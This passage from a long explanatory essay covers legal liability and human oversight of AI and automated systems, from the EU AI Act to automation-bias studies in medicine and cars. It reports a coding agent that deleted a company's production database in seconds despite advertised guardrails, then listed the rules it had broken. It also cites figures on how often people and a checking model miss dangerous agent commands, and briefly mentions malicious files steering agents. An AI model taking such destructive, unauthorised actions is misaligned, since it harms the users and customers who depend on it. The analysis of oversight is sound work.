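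A claimant suing Railway could also point to a very good alternative design. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours to let customers undo them, but its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted data at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, and Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as admitting some culpability. American evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later fix to prove a defect, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make one. That rule would not exclude the website's delay, which existed before the accident.

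Cursor's share is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments, which might support a claim that Cursor broke a promise. He also emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and less reliable than the record of its commands, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its conduct when asked.

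PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. That Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The remaining harm was the weekend's disruption, which mostly affected people who had never used Cursor.

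### Contracts and financial losses

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. A company in its position has to start with what the vendors told it to check. In August 2026, Anthropic told users on its Claude Code security page, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". AWS warns that Kiro matches trusted commands in a simple way, "putting full responsibility on you to carefully configure trusted patterns".

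These sentences are in product documentation, and whether they bind a customer depends on the contract. Even if they don't, a vendor can use them to argue that the customer knew the risk. Anthropic's sentence helps the company most when a user approved an action by mistake, and much less when the agent acted in auto mode without first proposing the action to the user.

Commercial software contracts also commonly exclude lost profits and cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400. If an agent causes a $150,000 loss, the firm can recover only 1.6% of it, which is less than the legal fees for pursuing the claim. American courts usually enforce these limits between businesses, though many states make exceptions for fraud or gross negligence.

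The economic-loss rule usually prevents a business from getting around its contract by suing in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability. Under the rule, a buyer can't use tort law to recover purely financial losses from a product that fails or damages only itself. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about supertankers whose turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that businesses can account for such risks when they negotiate the price and warranty.

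The rule does not normally cover damage to other property, so much depends on whether a database counts as that. PocketOS could argue that its data was separate from anything Cursor or Railway had sold it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1997 about fishing equipment that a ship's first owner had added after buying the ship. But courts have often doubted that data is tangible property, and a federal appeals court held that it was not in a 2003 dispute over AOL's insurance. Some states also apply the rule to other property if the loss is the kind that the contract was about. In 1992 Michigan's supreme court applied it against dairy farmers who said a milking system had injured their cows. The loss of a database seems at least as closely related to a contract for a coding agent as the cows' injuries were to the contract for the milking system.

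The rental firms had no contract with Cursor or Railway that could limit their claims, but courts are reluctant to let strangers recover purely financial losses for negligence. California's supreme court refused in 2019 to let local businesses recover such losses after a huge gas leak. The firms' most obvious claim is against PocketOS, under their contracts with it.

### What the EU directive leaves out

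The EU's new product liability directive bars contractual waivers, but only natural persons can claim under it, so it doesn't help a company like PocketOS. Its exclusions for professional use also rule out most other damage a coding agent is likely to cause.

The directive excludes property only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes data that the owner uses professionally even part of the time. If an agent ruined a freelancer's laptop that held client files and family photographs, the freelancer could claim for the laptop and the photographs but not for the client files. In November 2026 an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A European professor in that position would probably have no claim under the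 directive, because lecture notes are used professionally.

According to the directive's preamble, there may be no loss to compensate, even for private data, if the owner can recover it for free, for example from a backup. The ban on waivers therefore mostly protects hobbyists, whose losses are usually small.

If a developer merged an agent's faulty code into the software for an insulin pump, a patient could sue the pump's maker for physical injury, and the licence between the developer and the agent's vendor would not limit that claim. The pump maker might then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the licence would again be an obstacle.

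### When a flaw behind a prompt counts as a vulnerability

Vendors have to decide who is responsible for an approval long before a court does. Suppose a security researcher finds that a malicious file can lead an agent to propose a harmful action that runs only if the user approves it. The vendor can treat this as a vulnerability and fix it, or regard the approval as the user's decision.

Under its published criteria for Windows, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, considers whether a flaw defeats a security boundary or security feature that the company has undertaken to defend, and whether the flaw is serious enough to warrant a security update. Microsoft does not count User Account Control, the Windows prompt that requests permission for major changes, as such a boundary, so a way around it doesn't automatically qualify for an update. Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems is less strict about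 user involvement. A flaw that needs a click from the victim ranks below one that needs none, but it can still count. CVSS, the industry's common scoring system, likewise gives a flaw a lower score if it depends on the user doing something.

Anthropic's advisories suggest that it distinguishes between bypassing a prompt and obtaining the user's approval. In 2025 it issued advisories for flaws that let commands run in Claude Code without the required confirmation, or before the user had agreed to trust a folder. But its documentation describes it as normal that a command the user approves in Manual mode "can still write anywhere your user account can". OpenAI relies on a sandbox, which gives it a firmer boundary, since an unapproved escape would be a failure whatever the user had clicked before.

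The line is sensible if the user understood the request. It works badly if the prompt hides or misdescribes what will happen, because the user has then approved something other than what the agent does. Cerner's order screen had that problem, and the surgeon's approval did not settle the case.

A vendor's classification of a report determines whether it leads to a security fix, but it wouldn't bind a court. A product liability case depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and the design reasonable. Rejecting a report because the user has to click "approve" may hurt the vendor later, since the report is evidence that the vendor knew some users would click it.

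## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems, requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A maker that fails to do this may later find it harder to blame the overseer in court. Vendors of coding agents, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves how much information to show the user in an approval prompt.

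The Act splits responsibility between a provider, which develops an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it under its own authority. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor who reads its results is the overseer.

### The clauses of Article 14

Article 14(1), as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define effective oversight. Still, the requirement is more demanding than the American exemption for clinical software, which depends on whether the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the recommendations, because Article 14 requires the design to actually make oversight effective.

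Article 14(2) requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. That probably includes a doctor who accepts recommendations without reading them, so a provider can't design oversight only for doctors who read everything.

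Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Ability | What it might mean for a program that recommends drugs |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The doctor knows that the program had little data on pregnant patients, and can see when a test result is missing |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The program asks for the doctor's own choice before it displays a recommendation |
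| Interpret the output correctly | A score comes with its meaning and its likely error |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The doctor can prescribe something else without filling in a long form |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Staff can switch the program off without losing existing prescriptions |

The power to override is of little use to a doctor who can't tell that a recommendation is wrong, so adding a "reject" button is not enough to satisfy Article 14. The list also leaves out time, so a doctor could have every ability in the table but only ten seconds to use them. Paragraph 3 partly addresses this by requiring oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

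Only paragraph 5 sets a number of overseers. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but if the second tends to follow the first, the figure could approach 20%. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border control and asylum.

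### Where the provider's duty ends

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the order of priority. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. American courts apply a similar principle when they hold that a warning does not replace a reasonable safer design. Article 9 is less strict than the quoted words suggest, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and it requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", which the provider initially judges.

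A provider that relies on overseers to reduce risk needs to estimate their miss rate. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. A maximum miss rate would be an obvious threshold, but the provider does not have to set one.

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 9 makes it difficult for the provider to leave all the oversight measures to a deployer such as a hospital, because the provider has to reduce risks through design where it can.

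According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources. The provider is therefore responsible for what the doctor can see and do on the screen, and the hospital for who uses it and how they work.

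This division does not match the causes of automation bias very well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that fatigue, workload and working conditions contribute to the bias, and the provider can't control these. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations. The paper argues that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers also have a duty to make overseers aware of the bias. That seems right, since a hospital could hardly give "necessary support" while ignoring the one bias the Act names.

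### Human review as a way out of the high-risk class

There are two routes into the high-risk class, both on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The other covers the uses in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and asylum. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because it does one of the following:

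- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review";
- prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The provider makes the assessment itself, but must document it and register the system.

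Human review therefore matters most for systems that detect patterns. Such a system might flag a benefits officer's decision for review because it differs from earlier decisions in similar cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes "proper" review as meaningful and comprehensive, covering both what the first assessor considered and the system's result. The system should also explain the discrepancy.

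Under the draft, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision, even if an official has the final say. The FDA, by contrast, does not regulate some clinical software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in Article 6(3), whose conditions do not take automation bias into account. A system meant only to support a decision may in practice determine it because people over-rely on it. The exemption for systems that detect patterns is also somewhat circular, because it depends on proper human review, yet an exempt provider has no duty under Article 14 to make that review effective. The draft guidelines narrow the gap, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they are not binding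 and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, even if a human formally controls the lending decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

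### Cars, coding agents and clinical software

Articles 9, 14 and 26 largely miss two of the three kinds of supervised product.

Cars that need type approval fall under Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and these don't include the oversight articles. The oversight articles therefore don't cover lane assistance, although the European Commission's draft guidelines give it as an example of a safety component because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. Lawmakers intend to add corresponding requirements to the car rules later, but for now driver monitoring depends on type-approval rules such as UN Regulation 171. Even if the oversight articles applied, a private driver wouldn't have a deployer's duties, because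 Article 2(10), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk class because software development is not an Annex III use, but a more general agent could be high-risk. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as presuming that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. A vendor that advertises its agent for recruitment may not be able to avoid the high-risk class by excluding that use only in its terms of service. Splitting the work among several agents would not help either, because under the draft, linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system.

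The Act's wording would suit coding agents quite well. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to press a stop button. But the overseer's power to "reverse" an output would suggest delaying deletions so that they can be undone, as Railway's website already did.

Clinical decision support is the main exception. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an outside body. Software that needs this assessment and uses AI is high-risk and does not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The kidney program that the FDA gives as an example of exempt software in the United States could therefore be high-risk in Europe, if it counts as AI. Its provider may still face fewer requirements. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 because other product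 law gives equal or better protection.

### Dates and standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendments postponed them but did not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
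| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

A company that sells the first copy of a program in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. Most software changes too often for this exemption to last. But it gives a company with a poor interface a reason not to redesign it, because the redesign might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

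One reason for the delay is the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a newly developed standard, EN 18228, that turns Article 9 into a structured process. The standards bodies planned to cover human oversight in a separate standard, along with logging and transparency.

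The Commission's guidance is late too. The Act required guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists 23 July as the deadline for public comments. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could clarify what effective oversight means.

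### Can anyone enforce a duty about awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that authorities can easily enforce it, because awareness of the bias is a state of mind and a provider may think it is enough to add a paragraph about it to the manual. They reject that reading because the Article requires oversight to be effective. If automation bias occurs, they think that could be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

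Someone would still have to prove that automation bias occurred. A single wrong decision rarely shows it, since a doctor can accept bad advice for many reasons. Recreating the situation in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the records for signs of inattention, such as approvals a few seconds apart.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In an example they take from other researchers, a provider of recruitment software says that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer could reasonably consider this fair with such small numbers, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context. It is hard to show that automation bias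 caused a mistake if nobody can say that accepting the result was a mistake.

These problems are serious in a dispute over one decision, but a regulator can look at many decisions. Suppose a provider gives doctors 100 cases in which the program's advice is wrong, and they follow it in 40. Comparable doctors who see the same cases without the program make the same mistake in 10. The difference of 30 percentage points is good evidence of over-reliance, even without proof of what any doctor was thinking. NHTSA similarly reasoned from a pattern when it investigated Autopilot. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that such testing could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. The extra cost seems reasonable for medical software, which already needs clinical evidence.

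The right answer is also clearer in some tasks than in others. Prescribing penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy is plainly wrong, but two careful officials may disagree about an asylum claim. A test should also count the correct recommendations that doctors reject, because Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make people distrust good advice.

Their objection is right about the awareness clause. A doctor can know all about automation bias and still miss an error, and the Act does not set an acceptable miss rate. But an authority can instead argue that the overseer could not interpret the output or notice an anomaly, and it can check both by looking at the screen and testing people on it. Existing experiments on human overseers suggest how to design such a test.

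### From a breach to a presumption of defect

The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation, but a breach of it can help them win a claim under the EU's new product liability directive. Article 10 of that directive requires a court to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not comply with "mandatory product safety requirements" intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act probably qualifies in a case of physical injury, since protecting health and safety is one of its stated aims. The presumption is of little use to a job applicant wrongly rejected by an Annex III system, because the directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, not lost opportunities.

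Suppose a hospital uses a program that sorts emergency patients with chest pain. It labels 10,000 of them "low risk". For 9,000, the label has very high confidence, and 18 of these patients are having heart attacks. For the other 1,000, the label has low confidence, often because a blood test is missing, and 100 of these patients are having heart attacks. The screen shows the same green label for everyone. The doctors have time to check 1,000 patients, and they find every heart attack among those they check.

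| What the screen displays | Whom the doctors check | Heart attacks caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same label for everyone | 1,000 patients at random | About 12 of 118 | 90% |
| The label and a warning when the program is unsure | The 1,000 uncertain patients | 100 of 118 | 15% |

The program and the doctors' workload are the same in both rows. Hiding the uncertainty makes the doctors miss six times as many heart attacks.

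One of the uncertain patients goes home and suffers permanent heart damage. She sues the provider, arguing that the doctor could not interpret the green label correctly or see that a test was missing. The provider replies that the doctor was free to order the test and that the manual explains the label. This reply is weak because the program had already calculated its uncertainty, so displaying it was technically feasible, and Article 9 does not let the provider rely on the manual instead.

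If the court finds a breach, it must presume that the program was defective. The claimant should also benefit from the directive's presumption that the defect caused the harm, because a missed heart attack seems to be a typical result of hidden uncertainty. To rebut these presumptions, the provider might produce a log showing that the doctor opened a detailed view and saw that the test was missing, or evidence that doctors elsewhere saw a warning and sent similar patients home anyway.

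The argument would not help the 18 patients for whom the program gave a wrong result with high confidence, because there was no uncertainty to display. They would have to argue that the program was not accurate enough or was defective for some other reason.

A bigger obstacle is that Article 14 will not apply to medical software until August 2028, well after the directive does, and some older programs may never have to comply. In the meantime, the patient could rely on the EU's medical device rules, which already require makers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of use error from a device's ergonomic features. Even without a presumption, a court could consider the misleading label when deciding whether the program was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

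### When the deployer breaks its own duties

Suppose instead that the screen displays a clear warning, but the hospital has not trained its doctors and gives them thirty seconds per patient. The hospital has probably breached Article 26. That breach does not create a presumption against the provider, because the presumption depends on whether the product complies, while Article 26 governs the deployer's conduct. The patient's better claim is against the hospital, under national law.

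A deployer's breach can still be evidence against the provider. If the provider advertises the program as a way to see more patients, but its instructions require a five-minute review of every case, it has identified an oversight measure that few hospitals will carry out. That looks like a breach of Article 14(3), which requires measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Similarly, if most hospitals skip the training, the provider should expect that and design the program to account for it.

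Deployers must also warn the provider and suspend use if they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed. A provider that receives several such warnings while it still controls the software through updates can hardly argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

The Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a patient sues after a year, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the record of what the doctor saw, unless the rules on medical records required the hospital to keep it.

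## How often overseers catch errors

Measuring how often overseers catch errors requires a full count of the product's errors, including the ones nobody noticed, and few workplaces have one. A hospital's log may record that a doctor accepted a recommendation within four seconds, but not how many bad recommendations doctors usually catch. Most of the figures therefore come from experiments in which researchers plant the errors themselves.

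### Why people miss rare errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plant operators and pilots, how designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the machine, which people are also unreliable at. She drew on earlier experiments suggesting that even a motivated person's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Automation also takes away the practice operators need to take over, or even to recognise that something has gone wrong.

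Overseers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

Overseers who miss more errors when errors are rare are partly behaving sensibly. Suppose 90% of a program's wrong doses look slightly odd to a doctor, and so do 5% of its correct ones. If one dose in 10 is wrong, an odd-looking dose is wrong two times out of three, and the doctor will check it. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong, a doctor who checks every odd-looking dose will check about 55 correct doses for every wrong one. A busy doctor will learn to ignore odd-looking doses, and will then miss the rare wrong one.

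### When a better machine does more harm

The harm from a supervised product depends on how often it makes errors and how often the overseer misses them:

harm rate = error rate × miss rate

The figures in this table are illustrative, and they assume that every missed error harms someone.

| Machine's error rate | Miss rate | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Harms per 1,000 tasks with no overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
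| 1 in 100 | 20% | 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 300 | 70% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 0.7 | 1 |

A machine that errs once in 300 tasks makes a third as many errors as one that errs once in 100, but it causes slightly more harm because its overseer has mostly stopped catching them. As errors become rarer, the number of harms the overseer prevents per 1,000 tasks falls from eight to one, and then to 0.3.

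Harm rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate falls by a factor of 3 and the miss rate grows by a factor of 3.5, so harm rises. But the miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a machine that errs less than once in 500 tasks must do less harm than the worst machine in the table, even if its overseer misses every error. In Wolfe's experiment, the targets became 50 times rarer while the miss rate only roughly quadrupled, so people missed far fewer targets in total.

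The risky case is a moderate improvement that leads people to stop watching, such as when a car that needed a correction every day now needs one every month. A maker also can't assume that overseers will miss errors at the rate it measured on an older, worse version, which matters wherever a court or a safety engineer relies on an assumed rate.

### Drivers

Public crash data can't show how often drivers miss the errors of driver-assistance systems, so researchers have instead studied how cars monitor their drivers, how attentive the drivers are, and whether cars with these systems crash less.

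The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems in March 2024. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek (2024). None got a good rating, which IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* says requires, among other things, monitoring both the driver's gaze and hand position, and giving visible and audible warnings. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, its president, David Harkey, said that in each category at least one system did well, so the fixes already existed. The two Tesla systems had software from before the December 2023 recall.

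These ratings apply to equipment, and a car with a poor rating may still have an attentive driver. But the evidence on drivers is not very reassuring. In a month-long IIHS study from 2024, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it on and set off almost 3,900 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Many of those warnings came while drivers had a hand on the wheel, so the count overstates how often they were inattentive. NHTSA's Autopilot file has a different problem, because it includes only drivers who crashed.

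Crash rates avoid both problems because they cover everyone who owns the car. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. Harkey compared it to power windows and heated seats. The main study used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, according to Automotive Fleet. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention.

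Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. The abstract of *Convenience or safety system* reports that their rear-end crash rate was 26% lower on motorways and similar roads, but 43% lower on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have had the system on. The cars with partial automation also generally had better headlights, which may account for some of the crashes they avoided at night.

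The study has a serious gap because nobody knew whether the system was on in any given crash. The cars it covered are also much less capable than a Tesla running a recent version of FSD. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against FSD's safety, but it is a reason not to assume that a car that steers itself under supervision is safer than one that doesn't.

Cars without an overseer have a better record. In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars have different sensors from Teslas and operate only in areas the company has chosen, so a Tesla owner can't infer from this what would happen if they stopped watching. But it does show that if a car makes few enough errors, it may not matter what share of them an overseer would miss.

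### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can plant errors without hurting anyone, so they have come closer to measuring miss rates. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

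| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of these mammograms. Hospitals sometimes rely on senior staff to catch bad advice, and by this measure senior staff are more reliable than junior staff but still not reliable.

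Teaching doctors about AI may not help enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

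Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, a gap of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, the gap in the cases with errors was about 37 points. It may have been wider still among physicians who saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

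These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because both experiments compare it with right advice, which presumably helped the comparison group. A doctor who got a case wrong with wrong advice might also have got it wrong without AI.

A Spanish simulation had a better comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. With so few doctors, the 17-point difference could be chance.

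The 38.8% is the more interesting number because those doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without using it. Some cases mislead both doctors and software. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), the main test of whether a second reader improves safety is whether the clinician and the model avoid failing on the same cases for the same reasons. If a program is wrong in 100 cases and the doctor would independently make the same mistake in 39 of them, the doctor can catch at most 61, however carefully they check.

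Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the AI helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% without. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, and the comparison group had no reference tools, which real doctors do have. Still, an assistant can mislead doctors in some cases and improve their results overall. A patient in one of those cases might then have a sympathetic claim against a product that leaves most patients better off.

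Explaining the advice is a popular remedy, and the AI Act calls for outputs that overseers can interpret. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Classifying a case correctly may not be enough to protect the patient, either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested breast-imaging residents with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

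### Where AI and radiologists did well together

Breast screening also provides the best evidence for pairing people with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk, sent each to one or two radiologists, and helped them look for cancers. In the comparison group, the standard two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI group and 52,872 to the comparison group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

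*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that came to light before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse, as it set out to do, but it didn't establish that the small reduction was real.

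Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The extra detections did not come from calling back more healthy women, since epocrates gives a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. (Specificity is the share of women without cancer who correctly get the all-clear.)

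This went much better than the experiments with planted errors, partly because the researchers counted the results of the whole process, including all the scans on which the AI was right. Another reason is probably the way the AI divided the work. It sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists, so cancers were less rare in the scans they both read, and human attention was focused where an error was most likely. That is a much easier job than watching a stream of outputs that all look equally fine.

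The MASAI trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A cancer that the AI scored as low-risk and one radiologist then cleared would appear among the 82 interval cancers, along with cancers that were too small for anyone to see at screening. This hardly matters to patients, but it means a lawyer can't take a miss rate from the trial and apply it to another product.

Another screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, looked more directly at whether people defer to AI and found some evidence that they don't. A radiologist gave a second reading after either an AI or a colleague had given the first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that reading. Radiologists may be more willing to contradict software than a colleague. But the AI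 gave more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen, so final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%).

### Developers and the approval prompt

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't measure how often they miss harmful commands, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes much closer to measuring the miss rate.

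A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

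Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the human testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, because the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. If they had caught these at the same rate as the rest, they would have blocked about 17. Human and automatic checks on coding agents therefore seem to share blind spots, a problem that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* raises for clinical software.

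The company was explaining why it had made auto mode the default, so it had a reason to publish a result like this one. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. A developer whose live database was at risk might check more carefully. Even so, developers would have to be far more careful than the testers to turn 14% into a respectable figure.

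Data from real sessions suggest the same thing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

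Anthropic was more cautious about auto mode in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reported that the checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. It also wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, though how many people do so is an open question.

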